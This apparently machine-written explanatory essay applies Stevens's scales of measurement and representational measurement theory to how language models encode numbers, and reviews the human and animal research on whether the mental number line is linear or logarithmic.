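# Do language models encode numbers on an ordinal, interval, ratio or modular scale?

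## Scales of measurement, and how they apply to a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. To continue "12 + 30 =" correctly, a model needs some way to represent 12 and 30 internally, and researchers have examined several models to find out how they do this. In some experiments, larger numbers lie further along a line, with spacing that shrinks as the numbers grow, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. In others, numbers lie on circles, so that 3, 13 and 23 share the same position, or on a helix, which combines a line with circles. Other experiments suggest that models encode each digit separately.

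These codes differ in what later computations can get from them. Evenly spaced positions on a line are good for subtraction. A circle of period 10 gives a number's last digit but can't distinguish 13 from 23. Measurement theory classifies ways of assigning numbers to things by the relations they preserve. Its terms (ordinal, interval, ratio) fit this problem well if we reverse the direction, since a model assigns activations to numbers. Nearly all the evidence from inside models comes from open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), and larger models may encode numbers differently.

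### Looking inside a model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or groups of digits, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of activation values called its hidden state, which contains several thousand values in a model with 8 billion parameters. Here h(n) denotes the hidden state at the token where the number n appears. This hidden state also depends on the layer and the surrounding words, and some models split 120 into three tokens, so an experimenter has to choose which layer and token to examine.

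A readout is any function that extracts a value from a hidden state, whether a later part of the model or a researcher's tool applies it. The most common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights come from regression or classification. The researcher chooses the target, such as n itself, its logarithm, or its remainder after division by 10. A hidden state usually has more activations than the experiment has numbers, so a probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Only its accuracy on numbers left out of the fitting is evidence. Even an accurate probe shows only that a value is available, and the model may never use it.

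Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most, without using a target. If the first direction orders the numbers by size, the researcher did not impose that order. But a direction with large variance may reflect something less interesting, such as how many digits a number has, and the model's output may depend on a direction with little variance.

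Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden state to compute an answer. The researcher runs the model on "20 + 5 =", stores the hidden state at 20, runs the model again on "10 + 5 =" with the stored state in place of the state at 10, and checks whether the answer moves from 15 towards 25. To test a single direction in the hidden state, the researcher replaces only the component along that direction.

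### Stevens's scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members could not agree, even about the one example they considered, the sone scale of loudness. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped to construct that scale, thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes that measurement is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on which changes can be made to the numerals while they still serve their purpose. These changes are called the scale's admissible transformations, and scales that allow more of them convey less information.

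| Scale type | Admissible change of a value x | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any increasing function of x | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | order, equal differences | Celsius temperature |
| Log-interval | sx^k, with s and k > 0 | order, equal ratios | density, on some accounts |
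| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | order, equal differences, equal ratios | length |

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 30 to 40, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero on each scale is set by convention, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Zero length is not a convention, so a rod that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

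Luce and Suppes note in *Representational Measurement Theory* that Stevens added the log-interval scale later, in 1959, apparently without seeing that it is an interval scale written differently. A log-interval scale allows x to be changed to sx^k, and the logarithm of sx^k is k·log x + log s, which is an interval-scale change to log x. A readout that is linear in log n is an interval scale for log n, and so a log-interval scale for n. Neither the interval type nor the log-interval type contains the other, and the only changes both allow are those of the form ax. A code that keeps both equal differences and equal ratios equal is therefore a ratio scale.

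Knowing the scale type is useful mainly for checking which statements depend on an arbitrary choice. By the standard criterion, a statement is meaningful when no admissible transformation changes its truth value. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) uses this criterion in a debate about the scores that engineers give to search engines. A meaningful statement can still be false, as in the paper's example that a Chihuahua is three times taller than a Great Dane, which is false in both metres and feet.

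Stevens's list leaves out some cases that matter here. A researcher may show that a code is compressed, with gaps that shrink as numbers grow, without showing that it is logarithmic. This establishes more than an ordinal scale but less than a log-interval scale. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, answers a critic who raised this kind of case, a family of scales known only to be smooth, increasing and concave. Rizza explains that the short list of scale types follows from assumptions that measurement theory does not require. These include that the attribute forms a continuum and that it is regular enough for a structure-preserving change to carry any point to any other. Alper and Narens proved that, under those assumptions, at most two constants, roughly an origin and a unit, remain free.

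Stevens's table also omits remainders, which matter more for language models than its other omission. Dividing by a period T and keeping only the remainder makes numbers that are T apart identical. A clock face does this with T = 12. The step from 11 o'clock to 1 equals the step from 2 to 4, so equal differences make sense, but the clock face alone doesn't determine whether 11 comes before or after 1. Stevens's table has no place for a scale with equal differences but no order, because each scale in it needs the operations of the scales before it, and equal differences presuppose order. Luce and Suppes allow for such a scale, since they point out that numerical representations arise in geometry without any order relation.

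For remainders on division by T, the admissible changes are ux + b, reduced again to a remainder, where u shares no factor with T. With T = 10 and u = 3, the digits go round the circle in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3. Adding 1 still moves every digit by the same arc, so this circle works as well as the ordinary one for adding last digits, although 3 and 4 are no longer neighbours. The usual way to build such a circle inside a vector is a Fourier feature, the pair of coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). The distance between two numbers m and n is then 2|sin(π(m − n)/T)|, which is zero whenever T divides their difference and largest when they are half a period apart.

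### What the theorems establish

Stevens classified scales by how their numerals may be transformed. Later theorists wanted to prove, from non-numerical observations, which scale fits a given attribute. Luce and Suppes divide this work into two problems, existence and uniqueness.

Rods can be laid side by side or end to end to compare their lengths. A representation theorem gives conditions on these comparisons which guarantee that numbers can be assigned to the rods so that a longer rod gets a larger number and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. A uniqueness theorem describes every other assignment that would work equally well. For rods, these assignments differ only in the unit, so length is a ratio scale. On this approach, the scale type depends on the comparisons and on the numerical relations chosen to mirror them, so the experimenter cannot simply declare it.

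Laying rods end to end has no obvious counterpart for sensations or activations, but difference measurement doesn't require one. In the description given by Luce and Suppes, who co-wrote the 1971 treatise that gave the theory its standard form, the observations rank gaps between objects. The aim is to find a function φ such that the gap from y to x is at least as large as the gap from v to u exactly when φ(x) − φ(y) ≥ φ(u) − φ(v). Any two gaps must be comparable, and the comparisons must never run in a loop. Adjacent gaps must also add up, so if the gap from x to y is at least as large as the gap from x′ to y′, and y to z is at least as large as y′ to z′, then x to z must be at least as large as x′ to z′. This condition plays the role that laying rods end to end plays for length. Another condition, solvability, requires that whenever one gap is larger than another, the set contains objects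 that mark off a copy of the smaller gap inside the larger one, starting from either end. Ferrante and colleagues regard this as the formal expression of equal spacing. A further condition rules out gaps so small that no finite number of copies would span a larger gap. Together these conditions guarantee that φ exists and that any other function φ′ that satisfies the same requirement equals aφ + b, which makes the scale an interval scale.

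Solvability affects which numbers an experiment should use. The integers from 1 to 1,000 satisfy it for differences, because a smaller difference can always be marked off inside a larger one at an integer. They do not satisfy it for ratios. The ratio from 2 to 3 is smaller than the ratio from 1 to 2, but marking it off from 1 requires 1.5, which is not an integer. The powers of two satisfy it for ratios but not for differences. An experimenter testing an interval scale should therefore use evenly spaced numbers, and one testing a log-interval scale should use a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

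### From numbers to vectors

When we measure rods, we represent physical objects with numbers, whereas a language model represents numbers with vectors. We already know how the numbers relate to one another, for example that 120 − 110 equals 20 − 10. We need to find out whether any property of the vectors h(120), h(110), h(20) and h(10) reflects that equality.

Put loosely, the question has a trivial answer. If no two numbers share a hidden state, a lookup table can recover n from h(n), and therefore every relation that holds among the numbers. Rizza makes a similar point about codes in general. Suppose someone wants to send the positions of three islands on a map. He divides the map into 35 squares and sends 35 binary digits, with a 1 for each island. The receiver factors 35 into 5 and 7, draws a grid of that shape and marks the squares. The string doesn't resemble a map, but the receiver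 can redraw the map from it. Rizza concludes that codes need not copy the structure of what they encode, and need not even be numbers, provided that someone can decode them.

One has to specify which readouts are allowed before asking which relations between numbers survive. Weighted sums are a natural choice because the main components of these models begin by taking weighted sums of a (rescaled) hidden state, so the next layer can easily extract anything a linear probe can. If the readout's output for the number n, f(n), follows a·n + b on held-out numbers, the readout gives an interval scale. If f(n) follows a·log n + b, the scale is log-interval. If f(n) increases with n but follows neither form, the scale is ordinal, and if it depends only on the remainder of n after division by a fixed number, the structure is modular. Different readouts of the same hidden state can give different results,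 so a model may well represent one number on several scales at once.

A readout can represent equal ratios between numbers as equal ratios or as equal differences. The readout √n does the first, since √20/√10 equals √200/√100, but not the second, since √20 − √10 is about 1.31 and √200 − √100 is about 4.14. Comparing ratios of positions requires an origin, and a space of hidden states has no obvious origin, whereas differences and distances don't need one. For activations it is therefore simplest to check whether equal ratios between numbers appear as equal steps in the readout. Among continuous increasing readouts, only a·log n + b, with a > 0, does this.

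### An example with six numbers

The numbers 10, 20, 100, 110, 120 and 200 are enough to distinguish the scales. The table lists eight of their fifteen pairs, with the step between the two numbers in each pair on a circle of period 100.

| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Step on a circle of period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 to 110 | 10 | 1.10 | 10 |
| 110 to 120 | 10 | 1.09 | 10 |
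| 100 to 200 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 to 110 | 100 | 11 | 0 |
| 20 to 120 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 to 200 | 180 | 10 | 80 |

On an interval scale, 10 to 20 is as far as 100 to 110 or 110 to 120, and 100 to 200 is ten times as far. On a log-interval scale, 10 to 20 is as far as 100 to 200, and 10 to 100 is as far as 20 to 200. A ratio scale supports both sets of comparisons, the first through subtraction and the second through division, and also makes it meaningful to say that 200 is twice 100. An ordinal scale determines which of two gaps is wider only when one lies inside the other. For example, 100 to 200 is wider than 100 to 110 under every increasing function, but the order alone doesn't determine whether 10 to 20 is as wide as either of them. On a modular scale of period 100, 10 coincides with 110, 20 with 120, and 100 with 200. With period 10, all six numbers coincide.

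Two different pairs of unequal numbers can't have both the same difference and the same ratio, so no two pairs in the table do. If two pairs share a ratio r, each pair's difference is r − 1 times its smaller member, so equal differences would make the pairs identical. In principle, this makes it possible to distinguish cleanly between an interval code and a log-interval code.

Differences and ratios can rank two pairs of numbers in opposite orders. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) give the example of 7 and 5 against 2 and 1, where the first pair has the larger difference and the second has the larger ratio. They discuss these rankings because the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that people may have only one way of comparing two stimuli. If so, a researcher who treats their answers as differences will derive one scale of sensation, and a researcher who treats the same answers as ratios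 will derive another, exponentially related to the first. Neither can tell from the data which scale is correct. Researchers who study models have an advantage here because they know which numbers went in and can check whether the pairs that come out equal share a difference or a ratio.

### Tests for a number code

Each scale type leads to a test. The weakest is the test for order, which checks whether a readout fitted on some numbers ranks other numbers correctly. A code can pass this test even if the spacing between its numbers is very irregular.

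For equal differences, f(20) − f(10), f(110) − f(100) and f(120) − f(110) must match within experimental noise. A stricter test compares differences between whole hidden-state vectors, such as h(20) − h(10) and h(120) − h(110). This test fails if any part of the hidden state tracks something else, such as the number of digits, so failing it does not rule out an evenly spaced line within the state.

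For equal ratios to produce equal differences, f(20) − f(10) must equal f(200) − f(100). How easily a probe can distinguish a linear code from a logarithmic one depends heavily on the range of numbers tested. Between 100 and 200, a straight line explains about 99% of the variance of the logarithm, so a noisy probe is unlikely to distinguish the two. Over the integers from 1 to 1,000, a straight line explains only about three quarters of the variance. A good linear fit over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence against a logarithmic code, and a good logarithmic fit over such a range is likewise weak evidence against a linear code.

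The fixed zero of a ratio scale is harder to test than it looks. A probe's output f should satisfy f(2n) = 2f(n), but changing the probe's constant term can make this equation hold or fail. Measuring from the state for the number 0, by comparing f(2n) − f(0) with 2(f(n) − f(0)), does not help much, because the researcher has then specified where zero lies and any evenly spaced code that includes 0 will pass. A meaningful test requires an intervention, such as doubling the displacement from h(0) to h(n), patching the resulting state into the model and checking whether the model behaves as though it had received 2n.

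For remainders modulo T, f(n) and f(n + T) must match for every n, and the values of f must differ for numbers with different remainders. The held-out numbers should come from ranges outside the probe's training data. For example, a probe for the last digit trained only on numbers below 100 should still work on 347.

Passing any of these tests with a probe shows only that the relation can be recovered from the activations. To show that the model relies on the relation, a researcher has to patch the relevant component and find the corresponding change in the answer. For example, if the code is interval, adding the difference between the activations for 10 and 20 should raise the model's answer by about 10, whether it starts at 30 or at 150.

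### Michell's objection

A set of numbers would not be enough to convince the psychologist Michell (1997) that there is a quantity inside the model. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* argues that establishing a quantitative science takes two tasks. The first, the scientific task, is to find out whether the attribute is quantitative at all. The second, the instrumental task, is to build procedures that estimate its magnitudes. Stevens's definition lets psychologists skip the scientific task, since it counts any consistent rule for assigning numerals as measurement. Michell looked up the definition of measurement in 44 psychology books and found 39 built on Stevens's formula. None came close to the definition physical scientists use, in which measuring means discovering or estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit.

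According to Michell, the magnitudes of a continuous quantity have a particular structure. Any two magnitudes are either equal or differ by a third magnitude. Magnitudes can be added, and the order and grouping of the parts do not affect the sum. There is always another magnitude between two different ones, and the series has no gaps. The claim that an attribute has this structure is a hypothesis that may be false.

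Linear probes are open to the same complaint. A regression probe assigns numerals according to a rule, and it returns a number for every hidden state, even at a non-numerical word such as "cheese". Its output alone therefore doesn't show that the model encodes a quantity. Positions along a direction do have differences, because activations are themselves numbers. But it is uncertain whether position works as a magnitude in the model, so that equal shifts have equal effects wherever they start. This is a hypothesis in Michell's sense, and patching can refute it.

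Representationalists answer Michell without defending Stevens. Luce and Suppes set out their position against the physicist Norman Campbell, who held that measurement needs a form of quantification that experiment can accept or reject, that joining objects together is the only known form, and that psychology has no such operation of its own. They accept the demand for experimental support and reject Stevens's attempt to relax it to "any rule", but they deny that joining objects is the only way to meet it, and difference measurement is one of their counterexamples. Michell himself allows that the evidence for a quantity may be indirect, as it is for temperature and density, and in 1997 he exempted Luce, Suppes and their associates from his charge that psychologists ignore the problem. He later criticized the representational theory as well. Michell (2020), in *Representational measurement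 theory*, describes it as a reconstruction of measurement as "numerical coding", which Stevens then exploited to certify psychology as a quantitative science.

The two sides still disagree about whether numbers are ratios that exist in the attribute or symbols that stand for it, but their common ground is more useful for studying language models. Before calling a code "interval", both would ask for evidence that its differences behave as differences on an interval scale should, and not just for a regression whose outputs are evenly spaced on average.

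### Formal measurement theory and AI

A few researchers have begun to apply measurement theory to AI, though mostly for other purposes. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that results from different AI evaluations can't be compared, and proposes a theory that would combine representation theorems with probability theory, the science of physical standards and the statistical methods of psychological testing. Perrier sorts familiar AI measurements by Stevens's types. A leaderboard is ordinal, since it shows that one model beats another but not by how much. A capability score from a statistical model of test results might be an interval scale. Energy use, training time and parameter count are ratio scales. The proposal mentions a model's weights and learned representations as things to measure, but it is mainly about comparing whole systems and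 doesn't analyze how a model encodes numbers.

A literature search found no published study that runs the axiomatic tests on number activations. Researchers instead fit probes, inspect projections, compare the fit of rival curves and, in the stronger studies, patch activations. These methods provide evidence about the scale type but do not check the conditions from which the theorems derive it.

Such a check looks feasible. The distances among the hidden states for 100 numbers give 4,950 gaps to rank. Rizza warns that with finite data, satisfying each axiom separately is not enough, because suitable scale values exist only if all the observed inequalities have a common solution. For gaps on a line the inequalities are linear, and standard software can solve a system of this size or show that it has no solution. Distances are harder to handle because they have no sign. Luce and Suppes treat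 that case separately, as absolute difference measurement, and its axioms are considerably more complex.

The requirement that adjacent gaps add up would already distinguish a line from a circle. It implies that two larger adjacent gaps make a larger total than two smaller ones, which fails on a circle of period 10 and radius 1. The straight-line gaps from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 are both 2, but 0 and 10 are the same point, so the total is 0. The gaps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are only about 0.62 each, but 0 and 2 are about 1.18 apart.

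## The human mental number line: why behaviour alone does not fix the scale

Researchers can inspect a model's activations directly, but psychologists mostly have to infer how people represent numbers from behaviour, such as which of two numbers a person picks, how long the choice takes, or where a finger lands on a screen. Their usual hypothesis is a mental number line, which represents magnitudes as ordered positions, with less precision for larger numbers. They have argued for decades about whether this line is linear or logarithmic, in large part because both versions fit the same choices.

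### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli grows in proportion to the stimuli's magnitude. Someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 needs 60 dots, not 52, to notice a change from 50. The constant proportion, here 0.2, is called the Weber fraction.

Gustav Fechner derived a scale from Weber's law by assuming that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. Starting from 10 with a Weber fraction of 0.2, the steps lead to 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, and after s steps the stimulus is n = 10 × 1.2^s. Solving for s gives s = log(n/10)/log 1.2, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. It takes about 3.8 steps to get from 10 to 20, and the same number from 100 to 200, so equal ratios become equal distances on Fechner's scale. But Weber's law only gives the positions of the thresholds, and discrimination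 experiments don't test Fechner's assumption that the steps between them are equal in sensation.

Stevens preferred a power law, in which sensation equals c·n^β for constants c and β. The square root discussed earlier is the case β = 0.5. Under a power law, equal ratios of stimuli give equal ratios of sensation instead of equal steps. Dehaene's *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003) reviews this dispute and concludes that psychologists never fully resolved it, partly because several mathematical models fit the same behaviour.

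One reason is that people must match an internal quantity to a number word before they answer, and the words have their own scale. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, describes experiments in which Véronique Izard asked people to name the number of dots in sets of 10 to 100. At first, everyone's answers were much too low, and the average answers followed a power function of the true number, as Stevens might have predicted. Izard nevertheless modelled these answers with a logarithmic internal line. She assumed that people also place number words on this line, but stretched by a factor a and shifted by an amount b. Leaving noise aside, a set of n dots then gets the word r for which a·log r + b = log n, so r is a constant times n^(1/a), which is a power function. Answers that follow a power law are thus compatible with Fechner's logarithmic internal scale. After seeing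 a single correctly labelled set, people gave nearly linear answers.

### Comparing digits and comparing dots

Educated adults almost never misjudge which of two digits is larger. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked whether people remember an inequality sign for each pair, count the space between the two values, or judge digits much as they judge the lengths of lines. Reaction times fell from about 620 milliseconds for digits one apart to about 500 milliseconds for digits eight apart, a pattern called the distance effect. If people counted across the gap, wider gaps should have taken longer.

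Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, report that the reaction times also fitted an equation A. T. Welford had proposed in 1960 for judgements of physical magnitudes. In this equation, time grows with log[L/(L − S)], where L is the larger number and S the smaller. The fraction L/(L − S) depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It is 2 for the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 8), and 9 for (8, 9).

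The equation therefore also covers the size effect, which is that people compare larger numbers more slowly and less accurately when the difference stays the same. For example, 12 against 13 is harder than 2 against 3. The ratio effect combines the two: performance improves as the ratio between the numbers grows. (The similarities between language models' hidden states largely show the same three effects, according to Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*.)

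The ratio effect is very regular when people compare sets of dots. In an experiment by Manuela Piazza and colleagues that Dehaene reanalysed, adults judged whether a set of dots was larger or smaller than a reference of 16 or 32. The response curves for the two references differed in slope by a factor of two on a linear axis but were equally steep on a logarithmic axis. The Weber fraction was about 0.17.

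Results differ for two-digit numerals. Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, asked 35 French adults to compare numbers between 11 and 99 with 55. Error rates fell from 6.8% in the fifties to 0.2% at the extremes, and reaction times had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the difference from 55. That logarithm is the same for 45 and 65, which are both 10 away from 55, but on a logarithmic number line 45 lies further from 55 than 65 does. The correlation is therefore not evidence of a logarithmic line. Welford's equation, which depends on the ratio, predicted faster responses to numbers well below 55 than to numbers well above it. The participants didn't show this pattern, and the researchers rejected the equation. Reaction times also jumped by 84 milliseconds between 49 and 50, compared with about 13 milliseconds between neighbouring numbers nearby,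 so the digits themselves affect the comparison.

Dehaene and Anna Wilson later had the same people compare both sets of dots and numerals with a reference. When the reference rose from 25 to 55, the rate at which people gathered evidence from dots fell by about half, as Weber's law predicts, but the rate for numerals didn't fall. Dehaene concluded that people compare two-digit numerals partly on a scale that seems to be linear and partly through an all-or-none signal of which number is larger.

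A distance effect for digits may not require a number line. In a model by William Banks and colleagues, people first label each number "large" or "small", and the boundary between the labels varies from trial to trial. Two close numbers often get the same label, which makes the comparison slower. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, consider a related explanation based on how strongly people associate each number with "small" or "large". In everyday use these associations closely follow the numbers' values, so they predict the same distance effect as a number line.

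### Two models with the same predictions

At least for dots, how well people tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, and two models of the number line explain why. In the logarithmic model, a set of n dots produces a position drawn from a normal distribution with mean log n and a standard deviation w that is the same for every n. In the linear model with scalar variability, the mean is n and the standard deviation is w·n. Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux have defended the logarithmic model, and Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman the linear one.

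Suppose a person sees n₁ dots and then n₂ dots, where n₂ is larger, and picks whichever set produced the higher position. Accuracy depends on d′, defined here as the average difference between the two positions divided by the standard deviation of that difference. With r = n₂/n₁, the models give:

- Linear model: d′ = (n₂ − n₁)/(w√(n₁² + n₂²)) = (r − 1)/(w√(1 + r²))
- Logarithmic model: d′ = (log n₂ − log n₁)/(w√2) = log r/(w√2)

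The numbers themselves drop out of both formulas and leave only their ratio. The table shows the results for w = 0.2.

| Pairs | Ratio | d′, linear | d′, logarithmic | Correct, linear | Correct, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12, 50 and 60 | 1.2 | 0.640 | 0.645 | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| 10 and 20, 100 and 200 | 2 | 2.236 | 2.451 | 98.7% | 99.3% |

With a thousand trials at a ratio of 1.2, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points, far more than the 0.1-point gap between the models. At a ratio of 2, the gap is wider but still hard to detect because people make so few errors.

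A small change to the linear model makes it exactly equivalent to the logarithmic model. Replacing each position x in the logarithmic model with e^x keeps the positions in the same order, so the person makes the same choice on every trial. The new positions lie around n, and their spread grows in proportion to n. This gives a linear model with scalar variability, but with noise skewed towards larger numbers. Any other increasing function would also leave the choices unchanged, so in terms of admissible transformations, choices establish only an ordinal scale unless we add an assumption about the noise.

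The shape of the noise can still be tested. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, point out that noise that is normal on a logarithmic axis is skewed to the right on a linear axis, while noise that is normal on a linear axis is skewed to the left on a logarithmic one. The difference is small. For 50 dots and w = 0.2, the range within two standard deviations of the centre is about 34 to 75 in the logarithmic model and 30 to 70 in the linear model. Izard collected enough answers in her naming experiment to reconstruct the noise, and it was almost perfectly normal on a logarithmic axis. Dehaene and colleagues wrote in 2009 that all results up to then favoured the logarithmic model. These results count against a linear number line with symmetrical noise, but not against one with skewed noise, although that model is harder to motivate.

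### Placing numbers on a line

Researchers use placement tasks to try to measure the spacing between numbers in the mind. In experiments by Robert Siegler, John Opfer and Julie Booth, children saw a line with 0 at the left end and 100 at the right, and pointed to where a spoken number belonged. Even kindergarteners put smaller numbers further left, but they gave the small numbers too much room and might put 10 near the middle, which is its exact position on a logarithmic line from 1 to 100. Placements became linear between first and fourth grade, but the timing depended on the range. Some children who placed numbers up to 100 linearly still compressed the line up to 1,000. If children make lengths on the line proportional to the distances they sense between numbers, the younger ones sense equal distances between numbers with equal ratios, and the older ones between numbers with equal differences.

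All these children had grown up with rulers, books and lift buttons. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (*Log or Linear?*, 2008) therefore tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. A computer screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. Participants heard or saw a number as a set of dots, a series of tones, a Mundurucu expression or a Portuguese word, and pointed to a place on the line. A separate block used sets of 10 to 100 dots. The only training was two trials with the end points, so participants got no hint about where to put 3 or 7.

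Mundurucu participants placed larger numbers further right, with 3 or 4 at the middle of the line. The midpoint between 1 and 10 is 5.5 on a linear scale and about 3.2 on a logarithmic one. A straight line explained 92.6% of the variance in their average placements of 1 to 10 dots, but this does not rule out a logarithmic scale, because a straight line would explain about 91% even if the placements were perfectly logarithmic. The evidence for compression comes from a regression with a linear and a logarithmic term, in which the logarithmic term improved the fit for every format, though only marginally for Portuguese words. A square-root curve would also have given the logarithmic term a positive weight, so this test is stronger evidence for compression than for a logarithmic scale in particular.

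American adults placed numerals and sets of 1 to 10 dots linearly, but they compressed tones and larger sets of dots. The Mundurucu with the most schooling placed Portuguese numerals linearly but still compressed dots and Mundurucu number words. So the same person could place the same number differently depending on how it was presented. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that the first intuition of number is logarithmic and that the linear scale is a cultural invention.

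Jessica Cantlon and colleagues replied that a linear number line with scalar variability could produce the same placements if people judge similarity rather than distance. The number 3 is three times 1, and 10 is about 3.3 times 3. Someone judging by these ratios would find 3 about equally similar to 1 and 10 and point near the middle, even if 3 lies much closer to 1 on their mental number line. Dehaene and colleagues object that this requires people to grade the similarity of numbers they can easily tell apart, and to have a sense of distance that they don't use when asked to place numbers in space. It also leaves the effect of education unexplained, since someone who had learned to use distance for Portuguese numerals would have to keep ignoring it for dots. These objections make the linear account less plausible but don't rule it out, because the logarithmic account also depends on an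 assumption, namely that people translate mental distance directly into distance on the screen.

Later critics question whether the placements reveal any internal spacing. *Money counts* (2025) cites work by Hilary Barth, Annie Paladino and others who argue that people solve the task by proportional reasoning. For example, a person could place 10 on a line from 0 to 100 by comparing the part below it with the part above it. A bias in judging these proportions can produce a compressed placement. If they judge each part by its square root, 10 lands a quarter of the way along, since √10 is a quarter of √10 + √90.

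Another proposal replaces the logarithmic curve with two straight lines. *Fast or Slow?* (2015) mentions an analysis in which separate linear representations for units and for tens fit children's placements better than a logarithm. *Psychophysics of Numerical Representation* also argues that representations that look logarithmic may consist of several linear pieces. Dehaene and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out different slopes for small and large numbers among the Mundurucu, so this proposal applies more to the schoolchildren.

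The evidence from children is also mixed. *More linear than log?* (2022) tested 3- to 5-year-olds with sets of dots. Their placements did not fit a shift from logarithmic to linear, and gave some support to a linear scale with scalar variability. The paper also reviews earlier studies, in which preschoolers' placements were linear, logarithmic or two-part, and adults of another people, the Yupno, consistently used the end points of the line. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* uses counting on the fingers of an open hand to explain why number concepts needn't come with even spacing. The fingers have a clear order and each step stands for one unit, but the gap from thumb to index finger is wider than the gap from index to middle finger, so in Stevens's terms the mapping is ordinal but not interval.

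### Subtraction in pigeons

Another approach is to set a task that depends on the difference between two numbers. In *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon* (2001), Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues trained four pigeons to peck a central key, which made a light flash after a varying number of pecks. After T flashes, the key went dark and two side keys lit up. On the standard key, the bird had to produce S more flashes to get food. On the "number-left" key, it had to produce I − T more, where I was a fixed starting number. The best strategy was to choose the number-left key whenever I − T was smaller than S.

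The researchers looked for the value of T at which a bird chose each key equally often. They used three pairs of values for S and I, with I always twice S: 3 and 6, 4 and 8, and 6 and 12. If pigeons subtract on a linear scale, this indifference point should be I − S, which is 3, 4 and 6 flashes respectively. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the numbers, so a bird that subtracts on a logarithmic scale should be indifferent at I/S, which is 2 flashes for every pair.

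For all four birds, the indifference point rose in proportion to S, though it was lower than the ideal value, for example about 2.8 instead of 4 at the end of the first setting. The time spent pecking had almost no effect once the number of flashes was held fixed. Brannon and colleagues consider it unlikely that the birds learned by rote which counts went with which key, because the indifference point moved to about 3.6 on the first day of the setting with 6 and 12. They conclude that pigeons don't compare differences on a logarithmic scale, but allow that the brain might represent number differently elsewhere.

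Dehaene answered that this confuses a number with its code. A computer stores numbers in binary but can still answer "2" when asked for 1 + 1. Similarly, a brain that stores log n can undo the compression before it subtracts. In 2001 Dehaene showed that a simple neural network passes the pigeons' test whether its inputs are linear or logarithmic, as he recounts in the 2007 chapter. The pigeon experiment therefore refutes a specific model, in which pigeons subtract logarithmic positions directly. It shows that equal differences can guide a pigeon's choice, but this can also happen if a later stage recovers n from a logarithmic code.

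Other experiments with birds have given conflicting results about the scale. In a bisection task, subjects learn one response for a small number and another for a large one, and the experimenter finds the number at which they switch. Between 2 and 8, the switch should fall at the arithmetic mean, 5, if the scale is linear, and at the geometric mean, 4, if it is logarithmic. *The Discrimination and Representation of Relative and Absolute Number*, a thesis on pigeons and humans, reports switches at the arithmetic mean. It also reports that the relative spread of responses tended to shrink as numbers grew, whereas both standard models predict a constant relative spread. Ditz and Nieder (2016), by contrast, tested crows on 1 to 30 items and concluded that the crows' number line is logarithmic.

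### Number neurons in monkeys

Recording from neurons gives evidence about the code itself. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller trained two monkeys to judge whether two successive displays contained the same number of dots, and recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Many neurons responded most strongly to a particular number. A neuron with its strongest response at three dots, for instance, might respond a little less to two or four and not at all to one or five. Dehaene reports that the response curves were lopsided and differed in width when plotted on a linear axis, but were symmetrical and equally wide on a logarithmic axis. The monkeys' choices showed the same pattern.

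If neurons' responses to 1 and 2 overlap as much as their responses to 2 and 4, the code spaces numbers by their ratios. The training didn't impose this spacing, since it used the numbers 1 to 5 about equally often, and five exact, evenly spaced values would have served the monkeys better. But a power function fitted the curves almost as well as a logarithm, and that range is too narrow to distinguish them. Nieder and Katharina Merten later extended the range to 30 and found that the larger the number, the fewer neurons preferred it. The logarithmic model predicts this, as does the theory of efficient coding when small numbers are more common than large ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the efficient coding idea to language models.

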